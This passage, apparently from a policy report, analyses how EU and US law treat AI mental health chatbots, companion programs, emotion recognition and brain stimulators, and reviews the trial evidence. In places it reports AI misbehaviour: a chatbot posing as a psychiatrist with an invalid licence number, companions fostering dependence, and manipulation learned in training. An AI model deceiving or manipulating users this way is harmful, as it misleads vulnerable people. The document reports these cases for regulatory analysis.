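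Britain is also still working out its approach. On 23 November 2026, its device regulator, the MHRA, announced a programme to explore how to evaluate and regulate safety measures in digital mental health technology (*AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026). Limbic already has a British certificate for a mental health product as a class IIa (lower-middle risk) medical device, so existing device law can accommodate at least some AI of this kind.

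### Judging the software by what it does

The American Medical Association wants Congress to make a product's legal status depend on its function and not just on the maker's claims, according to *AMA urges Congress to regulate chatbot use in mental health care*, a summary of an April 2026 report by the news site STAT. The research institute Data & Society takes a similar view in its *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*. The institute found that large language models regularly function as mental health tools whatever their developers call them, and that many developers choose words such as "wellness" or "companionship" to avoid device law.

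*Why does the FDA want to regulate AI wellness apps?* (2025), from the American libertarian magazine *Reason*, takes the opposite view. It argues that device rules would be a mistake because many of these chatbots are useful wellness applications and not medical devices by any reasonable definition. Cost makes this objection more serious. The head of one small software firm told the FDA's meeting that small digital health companies already face large financial and regulatory hurdles. If every supportive chatbot needed a clinical trial, users might have fewer choices, and the remaining ones would probably come from the largest companies.

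A test based on function would stop companies from avoiding device law through careful wording. But it wouldn't restore the line between treatment and enhancement, because the chatbot in Case A does the same thing for both users. Regulators would have to decide which functions, such as long emotional conversations or replies to someone in crisis, are risky enough to check. They could do this without deciding whether the user is ill, but they would also need to exclude language tutors, games and other software that sometimes cheers people up.

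### Brain stimulators for healthy people

Annex XVI of the EU's Medical Device Regulation extends the regulation to six groups of products without a medical purpose. They include decorative contact lenses, skin fillers, liposuction equipment and machines that stimulate the brain by sending electric currents or magnetic fields through the skull. A company that sells a brain-stimulation headset to help healthy gamers concentrate therefore can't avoid the regulation by saying that the headset doesn't treat anyone.

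The EU sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with stricter checks as the risk rises. At first, the rules for classifying devices that deliver energy to the body covered only those with a medical purpose. Non-medical machines therefore fell into class I by default and faced fewer requirements than similar medical ones, according to the consultancy Critical Catalyst. Some member states asked the European Commission to correct this.

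The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2347* (2022) moved non-medical brain stimulators from the lowest class to the highest, class III. The same regulation put lasers for skin treatment in class IIb and those used only for hair removal in class IIa, according to Baker McKenzie's *Italy* (2022). The Commission reasoned that stimulators change the activity of neurons even without surgery, that the changes can last, and that unintended effects can be difficult to reverse. It listed headaches, anxiety, seizures and atypical brain development among the possible side effects.

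Non-medical stimulators now face stricter checks than many medical ones. Under the ordinary rules, a stimulator that works from outside the skull and is sold as a treatment usually falls into class IIa or IIb. The maker of a medical device can also weigh its risks against the benefit to patients, but a non-medical product in Annex XVI must pose either no risk or no more than the maximum acceptable risk for its use. Its maker must show that it performs as claimed instead of showing a clinical benefit.

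The argument from risk supports this difference, since a healthy gamer has less to gain from a headset than a severely depressed patient. Under EU law, brain stimulators now need checking whether they are meant for treatment or enhancement, but the maker's intended purpose still determines how strict the checks should be.

Class III may still be too strict. The European Ombudsman (2024), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, considered one from a company that makes brain stimulators. The company had asked the Commission to suspend the change, consult again and publish the evidence for it. The Ombudsman proposed that the Commission check whether the member states' sources were comprehensive and reflected the latest research, and that it act if current evidence didn't support class III, for instance by adopting a new regulation. Citeline's trade press article *Non-Medical Brain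 Stimulation Devices* raised the possibility of a lower class. The European Commission (2025) has since proposed a wider revision of its device laws.

The dispute is about how dangerous stimulators are, so putting them in a lower risk class would not bring back the old rule about medical purpose. The FDA similarly refuses to treat memory stimulators as low-risk wellness products. In both jurisdictions, physical risk to the brain matters more than whether the user is ill.

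Regulators could in theory treat chatbots the same way. The European Union's regulation lets the Commission add a group to Annex XVI if the products resemble medical devices in their characteristics and risks, and the two versions of the chatbot in Case A resemble each other about as closely as two products can. But the Commission would have to define the new group, which would be harder to define clearly than equipment that sends current through the skull. "Software that improves mood through conversation" could cover anything from an AI therapist to a joke generator.

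### Children's brains and adult genes

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2025) uses the line more selectively. The non-binding recommendation covers technology that records or alters nervous system activity. It advises against non-therapeutic use by children and young people because their brains are still developing. For adults, it focuses on other protections, such as consent and mental privacy. It also calls for strict regulation of products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction, and warns against employers using neurotechnology to monitor productivity.

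On this approach, a child with a neurological disease could receive brain stimulation, but a healthy child should not use it to get better marks. The line is easier to defend for children than for adults. Children can't give full consent, a mistake may affect them for decades, and a healthy child can usually wait until adulthood to choose. These reasons don't imply that enhancement is wrong in itself.

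In countries that have ratified the Oviedo Convention, Article 13 goes further and uses the line in a ban on gene editing that also covers adults. This ban is more workable than a ban on mood-lifting chatbots would be, because gene editing requires laboratories and trained staff that governments can license and inspect. And "disease" here follows accepted medical standards, so a clinic can't make an ordinary memory count as an illness by changing its marketing.

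The ban has been easy to keep so far because nobody can reliably improve a healthy adult's memory by editing genes. If that changed, doctors would face the familiar arguments about patients near the boundary, and some patients would travel abroad for the procedure. Germany and the United Kingdom, for example, have not signed the convention, though their own laws also restrict gene editing. The line between treatment and enhancement also doesn't explain the article's ban on changing descendants' genes, which applies even when the aim is to spare them a fatal disease.

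A healthy adult who wants a better memory would therefore face three different rules in an EU country that has ratified the convention. Article 13 forbids gene editing for that purpose. Device law allows a brain stimulator once it passes the class III checks. A study assistant advertised as improving memory needs no approval under device law. The purpose is the same in each case, so the differences must come from the method and its risks.

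## How AI law applies the line

Device regulators start from what a product is for, whereas legislators who write rules for AI usually start from a practice that worries them, such as covert manipulation or software that poses as a therapist. The EU's AI Act bans certain practices but exempts some medical uses of them. Several American states have instead banned AI from providing treatment.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

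Article 5 of the AI Act lists practices that are illegal throughout the EU. The original eight bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking one. In July 2026 the EU added two more bans, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

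Article 5(1)(a), on harmful manipulation, has the most to do with changing people's minds. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide it into four conditions:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses the AI system in the EU.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
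3. The technique aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The changed behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

All four must hold, and a plausible causal link must connect the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls the threshold high and some of its elements highly subjective.

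None of the conditions mentions illness or health. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that is supposed to help people live healthily but pushes some of them to exercise without rest or water. If users could be expected to follow the advice and have heart attacks, the chatbot would be illegal even though its maker never intended this. It would be illegal because of the heart attacks, not because it is meant to improve healthy people.

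The ban on manipulative techniques can apply even if the company did not intend its AI system to use them. The system may have learned them from its training data, or because they earned better ratings during training. The company has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and it took proper steps to prevent serious harm.

Harm is the hardest condition to apply to changes of mood or preference. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly and is difficult to measure. In one of its examples, a companion program makes users so emotionally dependent that suicidal behaviour becomes a risk, which could be illegal. In another, a companion program's human-like manner keeps people more engaged but is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency, which is legal.

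The companion program in Case D falls between these two. Its user has lost interest in friends and the cello, but is not in distress and doesn't regret the change. To apply the ban, an official would have to decide that this was an unhealthy dependency and a significant harm. Because the fines are so high, the Commission also tells officials to interpret the bans narrowly, so the program would probably stay legal.

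Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. In one of the Commission's examples, quoted in an online guide to the Act run by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, a therapeutic chatbot for people with mental disabilities would break the ban if it exploited their limited capacities to sell them expensive medical products. The ban would apply even if the company called the chatbot therapeutic.

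Being ill can even strengthen a user's protection. Suppose the chatbot in Case A exploited both users' low mood to talk them into ruinous purchases. The user with diagnosed depression might count as disabled, and could then rely on the ban on exploiting vulnerability. That ban doesn't list an ordinary bad month as a vulnerability, so for the healthy user, officials would have to show that the chatbot had used a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.

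### What the medical exception adds

Recital 29 of the AI Act says that the Act's bans on manipulation and exploitation should not affect lawful practices in medical treatment, such as psychological treatment of a mental disease or physical rehabilitation. These practices must follow the applicable law and medical standards, "for example explicit consent" from the patient or a legal representative. Recitals explain a law's aims, and courts use them to interpret it, but they can't override its articles.

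The exception looks like a therapeutic use exemption for manipulation. But the Commission's guidelines contain three examples of subliminal techniques that it considers legal, and only one of them depends on the exception:

| Example | Treatment or enhancement? | Why the Commission considers it legal |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal techniques in treating a mental disease or in physical rehabilitation | Treatment | The practice follows the law and medical standards, including explicit consent |
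| A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking | Treatment or prevention, depending on the user | Significant harm is unlikely, and the benefits to health outweigh some temporary discomfort |
| Subliminal techniques that help people learn a foreign language faster | Enhancement | The system works openly, and users freely choose it |

The language course is an enhancement, since nobody needs a second language to be healthy, and it uses a technique that most people would find sinister. It is still legal because the learners know about the technique and have agreed to it, which in the Commission's view makes it persuasion rather than manipulation.

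The stop-smoking chatbot is legal for a different reason. The Commission calls it therapeutic, but doesn't rely on the medical exception or mention consent. It argues that quitting is uncomfortable for a while but good for people in the long run. It adds that the chatbot makes no hidden attempts to influence decisions beyond promoting healthy habits, which is a strange claim because subliminal techniques are themselves hidden. Presumably users know what the chatbot is trying to achieve, though not how. The argument is easy to accept because almost everyone agrees that smoking is bad for people. It would be much harder to defend a chatbot that secretly steered its users towards having children or changing careers.

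A practice can be legal even if it is covert and has nothing to do with health. The guidelines also give the example of security training that sends people fake phishing messages and exploits their biases without their knowledge. The Commission considers this legal because the manipulation is temporary, useful and does no significant harm. Consent therefore helps determine whether a technique is manipulative, but whether the manipulation is illegal depends on harm.

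The medical exception therefore makes a difference in few cases. Most treatments that patients agree to, and that are unlikely to harm them seriously, would be legal without it. It could matter if a patient with a severe brain injury couldn't make decisions and a legal representative agreed to a rehabilitation programme that used subliminal cues and carried a serious risk of harm. Because the patient hasn't consented and the programme might do harm, only the exception would clearly protect the clinic.

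The exception also doesn't help with Case C, where the software in a brain implant could raise a depressed patient's mood above normal. Recital 29 warns that machine-brain interfaces could make manipulation easier, but the clinic would not be manipulating a patient who understood the adjustment and asked for it. Article 5 therefore gives the clinic no reason to stop at normal mood.

### Reading emotions at work and in class

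The line between treatment and enhancement has a bigger role in Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, which bans AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Here the exception is in the article itself.

The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as facial expressions, tone of voice, heartbeat or a person's way of typing, so it doesn't apply to software that infers someone's mood from the words they write. It also doesn't apply in most settings outside work and education. A call centre may use AI to detect anger in its customers' voices but not in its employees'. The Commission says the ban protects employees and students because they are in a weak position to object.

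In Case B, for example, a university may not make its students use a version of the study assistant that infers their interest and attention from their faces. A student could still choose to use the same software for private study, because the ban doesn't extend to learning outside an institution.

The university might be able to offer such a tool to the student with ADHD for medical reasons, but the Commission interprets this exception narrowly. The tool must be a medical device with a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. Its use must also be strictly necessary and proportionate, which means asking whether something less intrusive would work. Anti-doping panels similarly consider whether a permitted drug would work. Employers and schools should act only on an explicit need, with safeguards such as a written expert opinion, and may not use the data for anything else.

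The guidelines also give examples of what the exception covers:

| Use by an employer or school | Legal? |
|---|---|
| Helping an autistic person, or making work or study more accessible to someone who is blind or deaf | Yes, for medical reasons |
| Measuring anxiety in people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals, where it would create a specific danger | Yes, for safety reasons |
| Measuring general well-being, motivation or job satisfaction | No |
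| Monitoring stress levels across the workplace | No |
| Detecting burnout or depression | No |

Most of these examples roughly follow the line between treatment and enhancement. A school may help an autistic student read classmates' faces, but it may not give the same help to a shy student who just wants to get better at it.

Depression is the exception, because it is a disease and software that diagnoses it would normally be a medical device. The Commission doesn't explain why a CE-marked version would still be illegal at work. The most likely reason is that screening gives an employer information that the employee may want to keep private, whereas the aid for an autistic employee gives information to the employee. If that is right, the rule depends on who gains power from the software, and the medical label is only a rough guide to this. Member states may also ban emotion recognition at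 work even for medical purposes.

### Two objections to the exceptions

One objection is that companies will call almost anything therapy. *The therapeutic caveat*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, criticised a draft of the Act that exempted AI for "approved therapeutic purposes" if users gave "specific informed consent". The draft didn't define therapeutic purposes, and the article warned that companies could stretch the phrase to justify manipulation, or hide a therapeutic claim in their terms of service. It mentioned brain-training apps, which are marketed as sharpening the mind but often make money by keeping people hooked. It proposed requiring companies to say how their product persuades people, explain why the therapy needs that persuasion, and support the claim with evidence.

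The final Act omits the draft exemption. Recital 29 protects only lawful "medical treatment" that meets medical standards, and a brain-training app for healthy people can't plausibly be described that way. The final wording is narrower in this respect but looser on consent. The draft required consent, whereas the final wording gives it as an example of a medical standard, though the Commission's guidelines treat it as a condition. The Act still doesn't define medical treatment.

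Medical device law discourages this kind of abuse. A company that said its chatbot treats anxiety, to benefit from the exception, would be declaring a medical purpose, so it would have to meet the requirements for medical devices. It could not easily tell one regulator that the product was therapy and another that it was only for relaxation.

The other objection, from health law, is that the exceptions apply to the people who most need protection. Psychiatric patients, children with developmental disorders and people in care homes could face techniques that the Act forbids for everyone else. Consent means less when a patient depends on the institution that asks for it. A hospital may also describe software as therapeutic when its main benefit is saving staff time. Critics therefore want proof that the technique is necessary, that no less intrusive method would work, and that patients can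 refuse without losing their care.

Under Recital 29 of the EU AI Act, a clinic that uses manipulation for a medical purpose has to follow the law and medical standards, but it doesn't have to show that a gentler method would fail. The Commission does limit medical uses of emotion recognition to what is "strictly necessary", but that is a separate exception. Some versions of the critics' argument assume that the same limit already applies to manipulation. Because it doesn't, their case for a necessity test is stronger than they realise.

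The objection is weaker for emotion recognition. The ban covers only workplaces and schools, so it never protected patients on a psychiatric ward, and the exception removes no protection from them. A hospital may use software that infers emotions from patients' faces as long as it follows the Act's other rules. If psychiatric patients need protection from such software, the EU would have to extend the ban, because narrowing the exception would not help them.

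### American bans on AI therapists

US state legislators have mostly worried about AI that provides treatment without a qualified person. Illinois was among the first to act, with its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025. The act prohibits anyone from offering or advertising therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions on its own or detect emotions. The state's professional regulator can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

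The law's sponsor said the target was AI that pretends to be a therapist, according to Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts use of AI in psychotherapy* (2025). The state also promised to protect the jobs of its mental health workers, in an official press release quoted in MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025). That aim may be legitimate, but it doesn't depend on how well AI therapy works.

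The Illinois General Assembly defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. The word "improve" covers enhancement, so the definition could include both users in Case A. However, the law exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy", so the maker's claims matter, as they do in device law. It is unclear whether a chatbot that replies to its user counts as self-help material.

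Nevada's definition follows the line between treatment and enhancement more closely. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) covers services for the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of mental illnesses and emotional or behavioural disorders. It also names several professions, including marriage therapy, whose clients may have no disorder. A company may not offer AI that is "specifically programmed" to provide such care, or suggest that its AI can provide it. The penalty is up to $15,000 per violation. Public schools also may not use AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists or social workers. Like Illinois, Nevada exempts self-help products that don't claim to be professional care.

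Utah allows AI therapy but regulates it. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) apply to chatbots that hold conversations like those between a client and a therapist, if the supplier says the chatbot can help with mental health conditions or "a reasonable person would believe" that it can. Programs that offer only scripted exercises, such as guided meditations, are exempt. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI before the first use, after any gap of more than a week, and whenever the user asks. The supplier may not sell users' health information or use their messages to choose advertisements for other products. The fine is up to $2,500 per violation.

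Utah also offers suppliers a defence if the state accuses them of practising therapy without a licence. To qualify, a supplier must file a safety policy and follow it. The policy must explain how the supplier involves licensed therapists, tests that the chatbot is no riskier than therapy with a professional, and puts users' safety ahead of engagement and profit. Aldhalimi (2026) points out in *Governing AI for Mental Health* that the clinical safeguards are voluntary, because a supplier that doesn't want the defence can ignore them.

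The three laws would treat the two advertisements for the chatbot in Case A quite differently:

| State | "Treats depression" | "Helps you unwind after a hard day" |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Illegal without a licensed professional | Probably legal, if it counts as self-help and doesn't claim to be therapy |
| Nevada | Illegal | Legal, unless the company specifically programmed it to provide professional care |
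| Utah | Legal, with disclosure and privacy rules | Legal, with the same rules if a reasonable person would still think it helps with mental health conditions |

Only Utah's law makes it hard for a company to avoid its duties by changing the advertisement. If the chatbot held long, therapy-like conversations about despair, a reasonable person might believe it could help with depression, whatever the advertisement said. But this test is less predictable than reading a label, because two competent assessors could disagree about what a reasonable person would believe.

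Five more states restricted AI therapy in 2026: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Rhode Island's law takes effect in January 2027, and the others are already in force. Most require a licensed professional to provide the therapy, but Tennessee bans only AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional. Nebraska also bars chatbots from claiming to be designed for professional mental health care, according to law firm Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* (2026).

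Some states have used older laws. According to *U.S. states are all over the map* (Lopopolo, 2026), Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters, in May 2026 for practising medicine without a licence. An investigator posing as a patient had found a chatbot called Emilie that said it was a psychiatrist, gave a licence number that the state says is invalid, and offered to assess whether medication might help. Texas is investigating Character.AI and Meta under consumer protection law over allegations that they market chatbots as mental health tools.

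Banning a treatment that works is harder to justify than condemning a false licence number. The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the state could deny its residents safe and effective care. Aldhalimi makes a related point about Illinois, whose law has no exception for FDA-approved products and so treats a tested device as if it were as risky as an untested one. Patients can use Limbic's AI voice agent in the FDA's pilot, but a psychologist in Illinois would probably break the law by offering one like it, even if a clinician reviewed every session.

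The Illinois law also treats professions unevenly. Its definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians. Aldhalimi notes that a psychologist and a psychiatrist could see the same patient and use the same AI tool, and only the psychologist would risk a penalty. That difference has nothing to do with the patient's illness or the tool's safety.

The federal government may challenge some of these laws. In December 2025 an executive order set up a task force to contest state AI laws that conflict with federal priorities. Colorado has already replaced a broader AI law with a weaker one after a court challenge. Aldhalimi thinks that laws in Utah, New York and Nevada could face similar pressure.

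### Rules for companion programs

New York and California have also passed companion chatbot laws that don't depend on the idea of treatment. New York's, in force since November 2025, applies to AI companions that provide continuing emotional support or act like a friend or partner. Operators must have a way to detect signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and direct users to crisis help. The program must also remind users that it is not human, both at the start of a session and every three hours during long ones, though the opening reminder isn't required more than once a day. Lopopolo reports that the state's attorney general can seek $15,000 a day from operators who don't comply.

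The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025) addresses the risk of "emotional manipulation" by companion chatbots, according to a legislative analysis. The law covers AI that gives "adaptive, human-like" responses but excludes products such as stand-alone voice assistants. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, it may be hard to tell whether repeated conversations with a general chatbot are "sustained" enough for the law to cover that chatbot.

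Operators of companion chatbots in California must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a protocol for suicidal users, protect minors and report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, a summary from a database of AI laws. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees (California Legislature).

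These laws protect ill and healthy users alike. A healthy person can become suicidal, and a company can't avoid its duties by saying its program is only for entertainment or friendship. But the laws deal mainly with emergencies and with people who don't realise they are talking to software. The user in Case D is an adult who knows what the program is and has no thoughts of suicide. If they spent four hours with it every evening, New York's law would require the company to remind them twice a night, or about 730 times a year, that they are talking to software, which they already know.

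### When companies want the label

Calling something treatment has opposite effects under different rules:

| Rules | Effect of the label "treatment" | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-doping rules | Can excuse an athlete from a ban | Athletes claim it |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | Can excuse a practice from a ban | Clinics, employers and companies claim it |
| Medical device law | Brings tests and other duties | Companies avoid it |
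| Therapy laws in Illinois and Nevada | Can make an AI product illegal | Companies avoid it |

Officials therefore need to guard against two opposite kinds of dishonesty. When the medical label exempts people from a ban, they may exaggerate an illness or a medical purpose, so officials should ask for proof. That is why athletes have to submit medical records and why the European Commission requires a CE mark for therapeutic emotion recognition. When the label brings extra duties or a ban, companies may deny their product's obvious medical purpose. Asking them to prove that the product is medical wouldn't help, because they don't want the label. Officials need something like Utah's reasonable-person test, under which a company's denial doesn't settle whether its product is medical.

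In Europe, the treatment label can excuse a practice under Article 5 of the AI Act, but it also makes a company subject to device law and, in many cases, to further duties under the Act. Medical devices with AI that need an outside assessment will count as high-risk systems from 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep technical records and allow for human oversight. A false claim of treatment would therefore often burden a company more than it helped.

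In Illinois, a company that says its chatbot treats depression faces FDA review and a state ban, while one that sells nearly the same chatbot for relaxation may avoid both. This rewards companies for claiming less, which is good if their products don't work. But it also discourages a company with a promising treatment from running trials to find out whether it works, because even good results wouldn't make the product legal there without a licensed professional conducting the therapy.

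The two approaches lead to opposite results for emotion recognition. The EU bars employers from using AI to monitor how stressed their staff are, because it wants to protect employees from their bosses, but it lets therapists use AI to detect distress in patients. The Illinois law is meant to protect patients from unqualified care. It bars licensed therapists from using AI to detect clients' emotions but doesn't limit employers who use it to monitor stress.

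## Mood and thinking: one system on both sides of the line

Lawmakers who ban or exempt AI treatment assume that it matters whether a system treats an illness or improves a healthy person. If it does, the two uses should affect people differently. Trials of chatbots, brain stimulators and study tools provide a rough check.

### Chatbots for people with a diagnosis

The best-known trial of AI treatment for low mood tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users to talk for the first four weeks. For the next four, the prompts stopped,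 but users could still start conversations.

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen by an average of 51 per cent among depressed users, anxiety by 31 per cent among anxious users, and concerns about weight and body image by 19 per cent among users at risk of an eating disorder. These figures compare users with their own starting point. People often join trials when they feel particularly bad and then recover a little anyway, so Therabot probably caused only part of the improvement. The people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing, so comparing users with them can't show whether the therapy itself helped or whether any patient listener would have had the same effect.

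The researchers also checked Therabot's conversations and were ready to step in if a user was in danger. Heinz, a psychiatrist, said that no generative AI was ready to work in mental health entirely on its own. The trial is therefore evidence for a supervised chatbot, and most people don't have one on their phones.

### Chatbots for everyone else

A smaller trial came closer to Case A, in which a depressed user and a healthy one talk to the same chatbot. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) studied 147 adults who were not in treatment for any psychiatric condition. Over three weeks, 44 of them used a chatbot designed for therapy, 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 did neither. Many people with depression never seek treatment, so the sample probably included both depressed and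 healthy people.

Both chatbots reduced scores on a standard depression questionnaire compared with no chatbot, by 0.47 standard deviations for the therapy chatbot and 0.44 for ChatGPT, which didn't offer therapy. The difference between the two was not significant, though a study with so few people could easily miss a modest advantage for either. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression.

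Two reviews from 2026 found effects of a similar size on depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies with 1,301 participants and found that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot user ended up less depressed than about 66 per cent of the comparison group. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* looked at university students and found a reduction of 0.41, but from only three comparisons. The students gained no reliable extra benefit from chatbots when the comparison group used another conversational program instead of receiving little or nothing. The students' anxiety also improved, but the larger review found no effect on anxiety.

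People seem to benefit both with and without a diagnosis, though none of these trials ran the proper test, which would be to give the same chatbot to a diagnosed group and a healthy group and compare the results. Ill people would probably gain more, because the depression questionnaire runs from 0 to 27 and someone who starts at 20 has room to drop ten points, while someone who starts at 4 can drop four at most. But this extra benefit would shrink gradually as starting scores fell, rather than disappear at the score where a doctor stops diagnosing depression.

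### Dose and dependence

An app can also keep people coming back without making them feel much better. *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes* (So, Sekizawa and colleagues) reports a trial that assigned 1,187 adults in Japan to one of three groups. One group took an online therapy course with automated feedback that offered advice and sympathy, another took the same course with neutral replies such as "Uh-huh", and the third was put on a waiting list. The feedback came from an older kind of language software, not a chatbot that could talk about anything.

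The feedback raised the odds that someone took part in a given week by 23 per cent. But average depression scores did not differ significantly between the three groups, either at the end of the course or three months later. Among people who had completed at least half the sessions, the share with probable depression three months after the course was 15 percentage points lower in the feedback group than in the waiting group. This is weaker evidence, because people who persist with a course differ from people who give up.

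Heavy use may even be a bad sign. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. These assignments made little consistent difference. The clearest pattern was that people who chose to spend longer with ChatGPT each day tended to end up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to socialise less with other people.

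This pattern doesn't prove that long conversations cause loneliness. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot but not the time people spent on it, and lonely people may talk to it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the average participant would have been better off without one. The pattern still gives a company a reason to check on its heaviest users, whether or not they have a diagnosis.

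Therabot's users spent about six hours with it over the eight weeks, or a little over six minutes a day. Dartmouth reports that they rated their bond with the software about as highly as patients rate their bond with a human therapist, and that use rose at difficult times such as the middle of the night. Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, had not expected people to treat it almost like a friend. A strong bond counts as a success in a therapy trial because it helps patients engage with treatment, but emotional dependence counted as a harm in the OpenAI and MIT trial. The two can be hard to tell apart when someone turns to the software at night, and the important difference is whether the user is getting better at living without it.

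In Case A, then, the diagnosis is a poor guide to whether the chatbot helps. It is more useful for judging how much could go wrong, because someone with severe depression is more likely to reach a crisis that the chatbot handles badly. That is a reason to supervise ill users more closely, but a rule that permits treatment and restricts enhancement would give them the freest access. Still, a healthy user who talks to the chatbot for four hours a night may need more attention than a depressed user who talks for ten minutes.

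### The patient who wanted to be a little happier

Something very like Case C, the brain implant for depression, happened in Germany. In 2012 the neurologist Matthis Synofzik and two colleagues, Thomas Schlaepfer and Joseph Fins, described it in an article called "How Happy Is Too Happy?" The patient was a 33-year-old man with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Surgeons had placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, and the stimulation had worked fairly well. When the battery needed changing, Synofzik tried a range of settings and asked the man to rate his happiness and anxiety at each one. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* gives the results:

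| Stimulation | Happiness (out of 10) | Anxiety (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | About 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | Roughly normal | Roughly normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | None |
| 5 volts | "Fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts. The next day, before going home, the man asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be "a little happier" in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused. The man gave in, but after a while he stopped coming to his check-ups.

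The doctors justified their refusal by arguing that a doctor has no duty to go beyond an established therapeutic level just because the patient asks, and that heart patients don't choose their own pacemaker settings. Synofzik told the man that people should leave room for their mood to rise and fall, so that they can feel good events as good. The doctors also cited the lack of evidence that extra happiness of this kind benefits anyone, the risk of causing mania, and the cost, which was about $20,000 for the system and another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care.

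But the doctors did not think enhancement was wrong in itself. They thought that the benefit comes in degrees, and that doctors need to look at how a given mood affects a particular person's life. They objected to using stimulation for enhancement over evidence, harm and money, all of which could change.

The psychiatrist Damiaan Denys faced a harder case. Brain stimulation had not reduced a young woman's compulsions, but it had suddenly made her very happy, and she begged to keep the setting. Denys turned it off, explaining that a doctor's job was to relieve her symptoms, not to make her happy. The line between treatment and enhancement clearly supports his decision, but it isn't obvious that he was right. The woman was seriously ill, and if the setting was safe, keeping it would have given her some relief while the doctors looked for a better setting.

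### When software sets the level

In Case C, software does Synofzik's job, so someone has to give it a target. If the German patient's software were set to maximize his happiness and minimize his anxiety, it would select 4 volts. It would do the same if it were set to raise the stimulation until his anxiety started to increase again. It would select 3 volts only if it were set to stop at "normal", and a person would have to decide which rating counts as normal. The choice of 3 volts came from the doctor's judgement and, to some extent, from a wish to save the battery.

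Some of the doctors' reasons apply to this patient better than others. The cost of surgery is no longer an objection, because the implant is already in place and a higher setting only drains the battery faster. The comparison with a pacemaker is also weak, because doctors can measure whether a heart is pumping enough blood but not how happy someone needs to be. The lack of evidence is a much better reason for caution, but only until someone runs a good trial.

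Even software that never raised mood above normal could suppress natural changes in mood. A doctor adjusts the voltage every few months, but adaptive software could respond within seconds. If it corrected every change, it might keep the patient at an ordinary level of cheerfulness through both a divorce and the birth of a child. Like an antidepressant that left a patient unable to grieve, it would do harm without going beyond treatment. A rule limiting how far the software could raise mood wouldn't prevent this.

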